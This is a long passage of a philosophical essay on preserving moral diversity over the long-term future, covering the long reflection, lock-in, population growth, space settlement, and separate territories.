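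Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) analysed 25 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2004 and also found that attitudes changed significantly within cohorts aged 60 and over. Kiley and Vaisey's test can miss this kind of change because it does not count a shift that moves everyone's answers equally in one direction.

Four years is also a short time in which to observe change in people. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six much longer panels and argues that people can still change lastingly after major life transitions. The disagreement has since narrowed. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that researchers generally conclude that adults sometimes shift substantially, but that lasting change is slow on most matters.

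Even slow change adds up among people who do not age. If 1 per cent of those who still held an opinion gave it up for good every two years, half of the original holders would have given it up after about 138 years. An opinion that looks fixed in a four-year study could therefore disappear, unless the rate fell or other people adopted the opinion.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to define 3,076 small subfields in which these researchers had recently worked. They then compared these subfields with 31,142 others in which a researcher of similar age and standing was still alive.

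After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. Their gain was largest among the most cited 1 per cent of papers, at about 38 per cent, and there was no increase in the least cited quarter.

These results support Planck's view that a death can open the way for new ideas, but they don't show that the ideas have to come from new people. Azoulay and colleagues found that the extra papers came disproportionately from scientists who had not worked in the star's field before. Many of them were presumably established researchers in other fields. Earlier studies also found little support for the belief that older scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

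The star scientist's standing seems to have been more of an obstacle than anyone's inability to learn. Azoulay and colleagues saw little sign that stars used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders apparently just hesitated to challenge them. MacAskill makes a related point about politics, that death naturally limits entrenched power as well as entrenched values.

A society without births or deaths might get some of this effect by making people leave their posts after a set time. But a star's retirement might encourage outsiders less than a star's death, because the retired star is still there to be challenged. The three economists warn against applying their results even to other sciences, where research teams may be much larger or smaller. Moral opinion is even less like the field they studied, and it has no equivalent of a citation count to show which new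 ideas were good.

### A society with no young people

The surveys cover a few decades in an open society where people had ordinary lifespans and children were still being born. Those children also influenced their elders. If a grandmother comes to accept same-sex marriage because her grandson is gay, Firebaugh's method counts this as change within her cohort, although it would not have happened without him. The share of change attributed to cohort replacement may therefore understate how much new people contributed.

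The part played by new generations may be overstated. Young Americans were more accepting of same-sex marriage partly because older campaigners had spent decades arguing for gay rights. Without births, the campaigners could have directed all their efforts at other adults, though perhaps with less success.

It is also unclear why young people are more open to change. If the reason is biological, a treatment that kept brains young might preserve this openness for centuries. If the openness comes from leaving home, starting work and meeting unfamiliar people, adults could regain some of it by beginning new careers in new places. But if people are open only because they have not yet formed an opinion, nothing would restore their openness once they had formed one. Researchers cannot compare these explanations directly because no one has lived for centuries with a young body.

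A ban on new persons in 1973 would have begun with a population in which 88 per cent thought same-sex relationships were at least sometimes wrong. Over the next 18 years, those adults became slightly less accepting. They became more accepting in the 1990s, by which time millions of younger and more tolerant people had joined them as voters, colleagues and relatives. The surveys cannot show whether they would have changed without these younger people.

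## The long reflection as a temporary freeze

American opinion on same-sex relationships changed so much in 45 years that other moral views that seem settled today may also be mistaken. Toby Ord and MacAskill therefore propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe, works out what is valuable before doing anything it cannot undo.

Ord makes the long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards acts on its conclusions on a large scale. In an interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives a warning example in Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it.

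### How long, and what would stop

MacAskill imagined in that interview ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)" in his book. In 2026, in the comments on the writer Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he said that it would ideally take thousands of years. He set the upper limit at millions, because a longer delay would start to use up an appreciable part of the future. If civilisation can last a billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, the same share as about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

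Ord would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* adds human enhancement to the list, and points out that humanity might decide at the end of the reflection never to leave Earth. Ordinary progress would continue. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, when scholars and artists pursued projects over several centuries while everyday life went on. People would need enough confidence about each irreversible step before taking it, but they would not have to settle every moral question first.

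Debate would stay as open as possible. MacAskill would let AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but would leave the judgments to people or hand them over to AI very gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a machine to find out what is right and then do it.

### Why it might still need limits on population

The long reflection restricts some of what people may do while letting their values change, whereas a value freeze fixes their values and lets them act on them. But values can change through differences in birth rates between groups as well as through argument, and a very long reflection leaves a lot of time for those differences to have an effect.

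If ten billion people stayed on Earth and their number grew by only 0.1 per cent a year, there would be about 220 trillion after 10,000 years. Earth could not hold them, so a society that forbids settling space for that long must also keep births close to deaths.

Even with a cap on total population, a group that grows faster than the rest could come to decide the outcome of the reflection. A group that starts at 1 per cent of the population and keeps a growth advantage of 0.1 percentage points a year would make up more than 99 per cent after 10,000 years. Unless its members changed their minds, they would decide what the reflection concluded. Over three centuries, the same advantage would raise the group's share to only about 1.3 per cent. Ord's shorter reflection could therefore probably proceed without regulating how many children people have, but MacAskill's 10,000-year one could not.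 MacAskill's limit on the population of any single country would not solve this, because a fast-growing faith can have members in many countries.

### Stocker's objection to the order of events

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity can make itself safe before it reflects. He thinks removing the risk of nuclear war would require a radically different political order, perhaps a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such an order is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer. Whether to enhance humans is another, yet MacAskill considers the possibility that intellectually augmented people would take part in the reflection. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* attributes the same objection to Hanson.

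Stocker also doubts that people would keep the halt going. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and many of their members would have to give up gains for descendants more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Longer lives would let the same people see the end, but life extension is another of the questions that the halt is meant to postpone. The first group to break the halt and explore the galaxy might also gain enormously. If everyone expects some group to do so, there is no point in waiting, which makes a breach more likely. For a 90% chance that the halt lasts 10,000 years, the risk of a breach has to stay below about one in 95,000 a year. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could achieve this.

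Ord guesses in *The Precipice* that existential security needs much less than a world state. The minimum binding international rules needed to keep actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone might be enough. In his exchange with Dai, he defends security before reflection as a rough order, since it makes sense to deal with urgent dangers first, but he admits that removing every trap and only then reflecting is a simplification.

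He could answer better by appealing to reversibility than to the order. Early decisions do less damage to the plan if later generations can undo them, as when countries renegotiate an arms treaty, than if they are permanent, like launching a fleet of self-copying probes that nobody can recall. Stocker anticipates this and replies that some political reforms, and changes to human nature, could not be undone. A world government may well be one such reform, given Caplan's reasons for thinking that one might never fall. Stocker's objection defeats a strict sequence, but people could still follow a cautious one, in which they reach safety through the most reversible measures available.

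Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, has a different reason to doubt the order. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate, driven by status and unaware of how bad they are. Such people might reach a false conclusion or stop early out of shared overconfidence, so humanity would be secure only once the process had largely succeeded. Ord is sympathetic but draws hope from the moral progress of the last three thousand years, which people made in worse conditions and with far fewer thinkers.

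Stocker also doubts that there is a single right answer for the reflection to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that good values can exclude one another, as the civic ideals of Athens and Sparta did. MacAskill allows for this, suggesting that people might compromise by giving part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. They might even divide the universe equally, at about a thousand galaxies for each of ten billion people, and trade from there. If that is the likely result, however, it is unclear why the bargaining should take 10,000 years.

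### A reflection that takes only a few years

Stocker thinks the best reply to his criticisms is that machines could do the thinking quickly. He cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10^36 mental computations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second, matching them in a millionth of a second. He answers that people would have to choose well for a long time to build such a machine safely, so they would need something like the long reflection first.

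The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* takes up a more modest version of the idea. It predicts that people assisted by AI might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand, so no generation would have to sacrifice itself for a distant one. A reader of the post objects that reasoning without experience accumulates mistakes. If each step in a chain of a hundred is 99 per cent likely to be right, the whole chain has only a 37 per cent chance of being right, and reasoning faster does not improve those odds.

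The quick version also needs superintelligence, which the slow version postpones. Ord meant the reflection to come first, because he sees no need to run the risk of building superintelligence so soon. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that if the machine's conclusions differ greatly from what people believe, society can either force everyone to obey them, which is illiberal, or let the machine argue its case like anyone else, which may persuade hardly anybody.

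The population problem also depends on how long the reflection lasts. The relative sizes of human groups barely change in three years, so a quick reflection could leave births unrestricted. But copies of a digital mind could outnumber humans in less time than that, so the reflection's designers would have to control copying from the first day.

### Hanson's fear of a halt that never ends

Hanson objects to the halt itself. He argues that small choices by many people tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. An authority that wanted to prevent this for centuries would have to control far more than weapons and rockets. He also expects people living under the halt to grow used to a static world of discussion and come to think of it as proper, even ideal. If ending the halt required a strong consensus, a small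 group could keep it going forever.

Ord calls this an attack on a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill has proposed a ban on all new technology. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, he has also explained that he did not intend an exact plan. He wants no formal structure. Philosophy had none for three thousand years, and he fears an official procedure could get stuck.

This clarification greatly reduces what a government would have to control, but Goldstein and Salib raise another objection. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that allows such growth will be transformed while it is still deliberating, and one that forbids it is no longer liberal. They add that liberal societies have been debating values for centuries, so perhaps the reflection has already begun and its supporters are proposing nothing new. Ord could accept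 most of this, because he describes the long reflection as continuing an old and messy process. However, he adds a short list of forbidden steps, which somebody has to enforce.

Hanson's point about endings applies even to a short list. Suppose that a hundred communities each hold a veto over settling space, and that each is 95 per cent likely to agree when the time comes. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

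0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 per cent.

Under a two-thirds rule, the same communities would almost certainly approve. MacAskill hopes for a goal that all sorts of value systems can endorse. That is an attractive aim for a debate, but it would be dangerous to require such agreement before the debate can end.

### Whether ideas would still face a test

A halt might also make people worse at thinking. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, deliberately attacks a harsh version, with little economic growth, capped populations and nobody leaving Earth, and grants that a milder one might escape the criticism. Larks argues that groups that misunderstood the world have suffered for it through hunger, war and commerce. Without these pressures, ideas would increasingly spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or help shame opponents. Larks thinks universities are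 already more vulnerable to this than businesses, which lose money when they are wrong. In an economy that did not grow, people could gain only if others lost, and much of their moral argument would be disguised lobbying for a larger share.

Ord's version keeps most of these tests, since engineering, trade and science would continue. The pressures it would remove are also poor guides to morality. Farming displaced hunting although it left people hungrier, and MacAskill notes that higher fertility or faster growth does not make a society morally superior. Larks makes the subtler claim that practical work trains habits of careful thought, which people then bring to ethics. This is a good reason to keep building things but a weak reason to let some groups outbreed others, because bad reasoning does not lower a group's birth rate the way it can make a bridge collapse.

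The criticism is stronger against a cap on each country's population. MacAskill wants fairly free migration during the reflection because it gives some evidence about which societies are better to live in. That evidence would stop once a successful country reached its cap, and people might rush to enter before it did. MacAskill compares the cap to laws against monopoly, but Larks replies that those laws generally let a company become a monopoly by serving customers well and forbid only unfair methods. By the same reasoning, a country should be free to grow through births and immigration but not through conquest. A single cap for the whole world would preserve the evidence from migration, though one country could then become large enough to dominate the others.

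Larks would rather people reflect while the economy grows and they settle space. But if the first settlers can hold what they take, they will have made many of the decisions before the reflection is over.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill describes how short-lived power could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in office for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their control can also grow in scope. A world that at first agrees only on a few minimal moral norms might move from these to a much more thorough lock-in.

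After n periods the leaders have held power for 10 × (2^n − 1) years, so ten periods cover just over 10,000 years. The table compares three regimes, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first ten years.

| Regime | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year periods, same risk in each | Practically none | Practically none |
| Each period twice as long, same risk in each | 35% | 17% |
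| Each period twice as long, half the risk each time | 81% | 81% |

Only the third regime has really escaped. Its risk shrinks so fast that, if it survives the early periods, it will probably never fall.

The enforcers of a temporary halt would be well placed to start this process. They would need some power to inspect laboratories and launch sites, and they could always cite another unsolved moral question to justify an extension. Even enforcers who sincerely wanted to protect the reflection might be as reluctant as a tyrant to hand over their power, because others could misuse it.

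But each extension in MacAskill's example depends on new means of control. If a halt began before superintelligence, as Ord intends, its enforcers would not have loyal machine armies, designed citizens or endless life. Like every government so far, they would rely on officials who grow old and sometimes disobey. Enforcers of a halt imposed after superintelligence would have all these tools. Goldstein and Salib add that no institution has ever had the uncontested world dominance that permanent lock-in seems to require, and that elections and divided powers exist partly to stop anyone from acquiring it. Their argument is more reassuring about a halt enforced by several independent powers than about one enforced by a single authority.

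### Rules that expire

An end date is the obvious safeguard, but end dates have a mixed record. Britain reintroduced income tax in 1842 for three years, but the tax still expires every year and Parliament still renews it. China's leaders suggested in 1980 that their one-child limit might be needed for about thirty years, and they kept it for thirty-five. The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then. Congress's ban took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. That date held partly because opponents of the slave trade were waiting for it. But a government that depends on a temporary power usually also decides whether to renew it.

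A stricter rule would end the halt unless a large majority votes to continue it. If a vote is held every 25 years and each has a 90 per cent chance of passing, a 200-year halt needs seven renewals and has a 48 per cent chance of getting them all. A 10,000-year halt needs 399 and has essentially no chance. Expiry rules can therefore suit a reflection that lasts centuries, but one that lasts 10,000 years would need something much closer to a permanent regime.

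Some lapses would also do more harm than others. If a limit on human births expires and the population grows by 1 per cent a year until the next vote, there will be 28 per cent more people, but voters can restore the limit. A lapse in the ban on settling space could be impossible to reverse. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. It would therefore make sense to let limits on births expire easily but keep bans on launches and mass copying in force until people vote to lift them. Even then, rivals would prepare their rockets as a vote approached.

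Ord looks for a middle course in the endnotes that MichaelA quotes. He considers having humanity lock in only the avoidance of lock-in, but prefers to delay dangerous options or require a large supermajority for them, as constitutions do. He also suggests that humanity could make its commitment to avoid existential risk very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn, instead of locking it in strictly with, for example, a fixed budget for total risk across all future centuries. But every increase in the required majority brings back Hanson's problem.

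A commenter on Dai's post proposes using present values as a check. The commenter argues that if nearly everyone came to want something that people in 2026 would actively hate, society would probably have fallen for a dangerous ideology. The commenter admits that earlier civilisations would have used the same rule to keep wives obedient to their husbands. If the check worked as a veto, it would amount to a value freeze. It might still be useful if it only triggered a delay and a second look, after which people could go ahead.

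### Viatopia

MacAskill has since made the long reflection part of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) introduces it as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager's education, which keeps options open before the teenager knows what to do with them. In a 2025 passage quoted in the forum post *why viatopia is important*, he had already described it as a society with very little existential risk, many flourishing moral views and thoughtful ways of making major decisions.

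The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill no longer wants the idea to require a long duration, because superintelligence might make the thinking quick. But he wants the arrangement to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, so viatopia shares the old difficulty of protecting openness with an arrangement that is not fully open to change.

He formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On the illustrative numbers used earlier to compare freezing values with waiting, a freeze worth 0.3 does not qualify, and waiting qualifies only if values are at least 57 per cent likely to improve.

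Goldstein and Salib worry that such a threshold could favour a coup. They imagine a well-meaning group that could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. Liberal institutions would reach 45 per cent for certain. The coup is worth only 10 per cent on average, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. The definition does not require anyone to maximise that chance, and MacAskill leaves room for the view that a future reached through dictatorship cannot be near-best. Still, the example shows why viatopia is a poor target for anyone willing to take large risks to reach it.

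A reader of MacAskill's essay suggests that society should remain a viatopia forever and never finally decide how to live. Stocker had similarly asked why people who could really sustain a long reflection, a shared philosophical project lasting 10,000 years, would ever want to stop. Hanson sees an endless reflection as the danger, but the danger depends on what continues. A society could keep revising its values indefinitely while it had children, traded and explored. If it also kept its bans on settling space and creating new kinds of mind indefinitely, the people who wanted those things would never get them, and no one would have had to show that they were wrong.

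## Separate territories as another way to keep diversity

A society could divide its resources among communities and let each use its share as it likes, instead of banning space settlement or new kinds of mind. Inside its territory, a community could have as many children as it wanted, copy minds, change its values or refuse all change, so long as it took nothing from its neighbours.

Separate territories, if they worked, would preserve diversity without anyone having to freeze values or forbid new persons. The case for restricting population assumes that a group that outgrows the others gains power over them. Separate territories are meant to prevent growth from giving a group that power.

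### Two communities with half the resources each

Suppose two communities, each with 1,000 members, share a world's 200 units of resources equally, so everyone has a tenth of a unit. Community A then grows a hundredfold while community B stays the same size. A now makes up 99 per cent of the population but still holds 100 units, so each of its members has a thousandth of a unit, while B's members still have a tenth each. If everyone had an equal claim on all resources, B would have about 2 units instead of 100.

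This protects B's share of resources but not its share of the population. Someone who minds being outnumbered, even by people who cannot harm them, would still want to limit births.

A's extra people can also work, so its total output rises even though its land stays the same. Suppose output grows with the square root of population, B's output is 1, and people start with forty times what they need to survive.

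| A's population, compared with the start | Total output | Needed for survival | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 1 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 400 times | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,600 times | 40 | 40 | 0 |

At its strongest, A has about ten times as much as B to spend on weapons. If A keeps growing, feeding its own people uses up the surplus. Better technology could raise these figures, and a larger population might invent it sooner. With fixed resources, population growth gives a community some power over its neighbours, but only up to a point, so B is safe if it can hold off an attacker ten times as strong.

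### Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago

The philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment about choosing where to live. You can imagine any world you like and move there, but everyone you imagine can do the same. The blog post *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that creating a world and leaving one take no effort or resources in this model. If you imagine a world of servants, they will imagine a world without you and move there. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world they would prefer.

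Real people cannot create worlds, so Nozick proposes the nearest equivalent, a minimal state that protects everyone's rights and lets people form whatever communities they wish, including communist or strictly religious ones. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes one of his reasons: even if a single ideal pattern for society existed, human relationships are so complex that nobody would be likely to design it in advance.

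Nozick's framework protects people's rights but does not guarantee that any community keeps its share of resources. He opposed governments continually redistributing property to maintain a particular distribution, so a growing community could gradually buy out its neighbours. However, Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, reports the philosopher Hillel Steiner's point that Nozick's arguments do not rule out a single initial assignment of natural resources. A world could therefore begin with equal shares and have no redistribution afterwards, whereas Bostrom's taxes would have to continue indefinitely.

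The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He argues that individual freedom alone does not let everyone live as they wish, because some ways of life need neighbours who share them. A dieter, for example, may be free to refuse doughnuts but will find it hard if colleagues keep leaving them out. Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. A common government, UniGov, keeps an army to stop invasions, prevents pollution from crossing borders and lets anyone leave. It also taxes people who move to a colony for its schools and leave before they have paid for them.

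UniGov also stops communities from broadcasting to others that do not want to listen, so a group that lives without modern technology can keep out televisions. This would slow the loss of members through conversion without preventing anyone from changing their mind.

Alexander doubts that the plan is practical, since no such frontier exists. *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) uses the word "nation" broadly, for anything from an internet forum to a country, so that people can choose a community instead of being born into one. Forums are easy to found, but they don't give their members any land or energy, and a majority in the surrounding country can still outvote those members.

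### Why defence has to be easier than attack

A protected share is of little use if a stronger neighbour can seize it. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill discusses defence-dominance, where holding territory takes much less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks that widespread space settlement could make the defenders' advantage last indefinitely, if star systems turn out to be very hard to conquer.

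A strong defensive advantage is also one of Assadi's three conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future. He notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would make conquest between them impossible. He is unsure whether defence will have the advantage before then. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance each century of finding a decisive weapon, the chance that every border is still safe after 10,000 years is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

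If defence is not strong enough, communities need an enforced treaty, perhaps one enforced by machines they inspect jointly. This would again require strong coordination or a common government. But enforcing the treaty would be a narrower task than policing reproduction, because it would only involve detecting invasions and preparations for them. Detection would also be easier, because a fleet is harder to hide than a copied mind.

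A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether immortal powers with conflicting values would fight until one had wiped out the others. If they did, natural selection would continue among a handful of regimes. This is a serious possibility if powers can gain from conquest, but if defence has a lasting advantage over attack, an aggressor would waste its resources and fall behind neighbours that didn't attack.

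### The first division

If nobody can take territory by force, the initial allocation largely determines who has what forever. MacAskill considers three ways to divide the stars. The first arrivals could keep what they find, an authority could auction star systems, or people could agree on a principle of fair division. A community with 1 per cent of the world's people, 10 per cent of its wealth and no spacecraft would get nothing if the first arrivals kept what they found, perhaps 10 per cent in an auction, and 1 per cent if each person received an equal share. Later trades and gifts could change these holdings, but what a community could offer in trade would still depend on what it first received.

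Equal shares for everyone, which seem the fairest division, would give groups a reason to multiply before the count, just as a population cap would give them a reason to copy themselves before it took effect. The allocation could use an earlier census instead, but groups that were small at that date because of injustice would then stay poor. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure may lead to bad results if the principle is mistaken.

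People with new values would also need somewhere to go. UniGov always has another empty island to offer, but once the universe was fully divided, no territory would be left for a community founded a million years later. The authority could keep a reserve and release half of what remained every thousand years. The reserve would never run out, but the tenth release would be only about a thousandth of the original amount. Alternatively, existing communities could sell or give land to newcomers, but the newcomers would then depend on those communities' goodwill.

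### Trade between moral views

Communities do not have to live in isolation. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides believing that the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. For example, someone who hates litter might agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops dropping litter.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think such bargains could be enormously valuable in the far future. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one group wants a good society of a familiar kind and another wants as much total well-being as possible. Suppose the Milky Way contains 99 per cent of what the first group cares about, while the second values all galaxies equally. If they divided each galaxy in half, each group would get 50 per cent of what it wanted. If the first group instead took the Milky Way and the second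 took every other galaxy within reach, the first would get 99 per cent and the second almost 100.

Some groups can even use the same resources. People who care only about bliss might share a society with people who care mainly about wisdom, if its members could be both blissful and wise. Two faiths that value worship equally but disagree about the deity have less to offer each other. Trade therefore helps most when groups care about different things, and least when several groups each want to use every available galaxy in their own way.

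A minority can bargain only if it has something the majority cannot take or forbid. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, the majority might ban activities that it values little but a minority values highly. Separate territories would limit what a majority could ban.

Separate territories would not stop threats. A community that does not care about animals could threaten to torture them unless its neighbours paid. If communities spent 2 per cent of all resources on carrying out such threats, and each unit of resources spent this way did thirty times as much harm as a unit spent otherwise did good, the world would be worth 0.98 − 0.6 = 0.38 of what it could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices.

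### The race for unclaimed space

Territory has to be divided before settlers leave. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models what would happen if each star system belonged to whoever arrived first. He thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 ships and two of them found new colonies. Settlers who left sooner with 500 ships would still found one colony on average and be further ahead. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until the leading colonies were only just replacing themselves. After enough generations, the people at the frontier would value little except staying there. Their descendants further back, if they kept the same values, would hurry after them instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that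 burns the easy kindling and moves on.

*The Great Filter* likewise concludes that others will come to outnumber colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to reproduce. Protected shares, like the property rights Bostrom considered, cover only what somebody already owns. A population restriction would have to bind every group with a spaceship, since one exempt group could start the race.

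Hanson's result depends on many generations of settlers, varied values, and colonies that are free to act on those values. *Space races* notes that if ships made long journeys instead of hopping between nearby stars, there would be few generations and competition might lead to different strategies. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

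Communities might also join the race by following the patient strategy that Christiano and Shulman describe. Suppose that a patient group's plans for a good society make its ships slower by a fraction ε, and that a rival sets out at the same time from a point d light years away. The rival surrounds it after roughly

d/ε light years.

If a group and its rival start ten light years apart and the group is 1 per cent slower, the rival surrounds it within 1,000 light years, well inside the galaxy. If the group is slower by only one part in ten billion, the rival would have to travel 100 billion light years to surround it, which is further than any ship leaving now could ever reach. Plans stored as data would add little weight to a ship, so a tiny difference in speed is plausible. But the settlers would have to wait billions of years for most of what they valued, and Assadi doubts that people would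 be so patient.

Claiming all territory in advance may not entirely remove the pressure to compete. The writer Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that competition would then matter only at the borders of each region. In his 1998 reply, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay free of competition for long, because regions would fear falling too far behind their neighbours. That fear is reasonable if a neighbour can invade, but much less so if defence is secure and no unclaimed space remains.

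### Children and the right to leave

Children are born into communities that the founders chose for themselves. In the earlier example, a child born in A inherits a hundredth of what a child born in B does, because of decisions made before her birth. The scheme works only if B can refuse her, because if she could move there freely, so could everyone else in A, and B's protected share would disappear. Alexander also lets communities restrict immigration, although UniGov's capital accepts anyone.

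His answer to abuse at home is free passage out of the community. Any child who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy, and an army punishes communities that try to stop her. Because a child may not know that other places exist, UniGov also requires every child to take a class about them. Nozick recognised this difficulty too, noting that a community may think it important to keep its young people ignorant of the alternatives. The class therefore limits each community's self-government and weakens its protection against unwanted ideas.

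Most people might stay even if the law let them leave. Alexander points out that Americans can easily move to another state, yet hardly any move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. In space, distance would make leaving harder. A trip to the nearest star would take more than four years, and one across the galaxy about 100,000 years.

Someone also has to decide what people can take with them when they leave. If each person who leaves B takes an equal part of its resources, and 1 per cent of its members leave each year without being replaced, B's holdings halve in 69 years. The shares would then depend on people's choices instead of staying fixed. If people leave with nothing, the right to leave is of little use to the poor, and after 990 departures the last ten members of B would own half the world. A modest payment, enough to start again elsewhere,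 would reduce both problems.

### A common minimum of rights

Some communities would mistreat people who could not leave, such as small children or digital minds whose owner controlled the computers they ran on. Communities therefore need some common rules, because without them a plan to protect diversity would also protect torturers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* says that Nozick later distinguished several layers of ethics and thought societies should enforce only the first, a set of rights against interference. Alexander's compulsory class goes further, because it gives children a right to be taught something.

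Any permanent minimum would be a small value lock-in, with the blind spots of the people who wrote it. One written today might leave out digital minds. If people could amend it, a majority could keep adding rules until the territories were no longer free to differ, which is the kind of gradual lock-in that MacAskill fears. A short list of rules that only a large majority could extend seems the least bad compromise, although the victims of anything it left out might wait a long time for protection.

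Enforcing minimum rights is even harder, because nobody can rescue the people inside a star system that is nearly impossible to invade. An authority strong enough to rescue them could also conquer their neighbours, so defence-dominance conflicts with guaranteed rights. Settlers could perhaps carry loyal machines that enforced the minimum rights from within, but this would bring back the risks of an AGI constitution. Moral trade is a peaceful alternative, in which outsiders could pay a community to treat its digital minds better, but it would also reward communities for threatening to treat them worse.

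### Change inside each territory

Borders do not stop value drift. B's members could gradually abandon everything that made them distinctive, and B would still keep its half of the resources.

Dividing the world into separate territories makes it less likely that a value disappears everywhere. Suppose twenty communities hold a value and each has a 90 per cent chance of losing it over a thousand years. If they change independently, the chance that at least one keeps it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. But if they all watch the same films and use the same technology, they may all change in the same direction. Isolation would make this less likely, but the communities would also learn less from one another.

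A community that feared drift could still freeze its own values. It would impose the freeze on its children, who would need the right to leave, but not on the rest of humanity. If the freeze turned out to be a mistake, other communities would show that people could live differently.

Selection would also continue within each territory. If one faith in A has larger families than the others, it could eventually control A's half of the world, through the same kind of population growth that once threatened B. The other groups in A could then ask for protected shares, and so could minorities within those groups. If this continued, every person would end up with a share to be divided among their descendants, much as copies would divide a vote. Large families would get no extra resources, so their descendants would be poorer with each generation, and someone would have to decide whether to let them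 starve.
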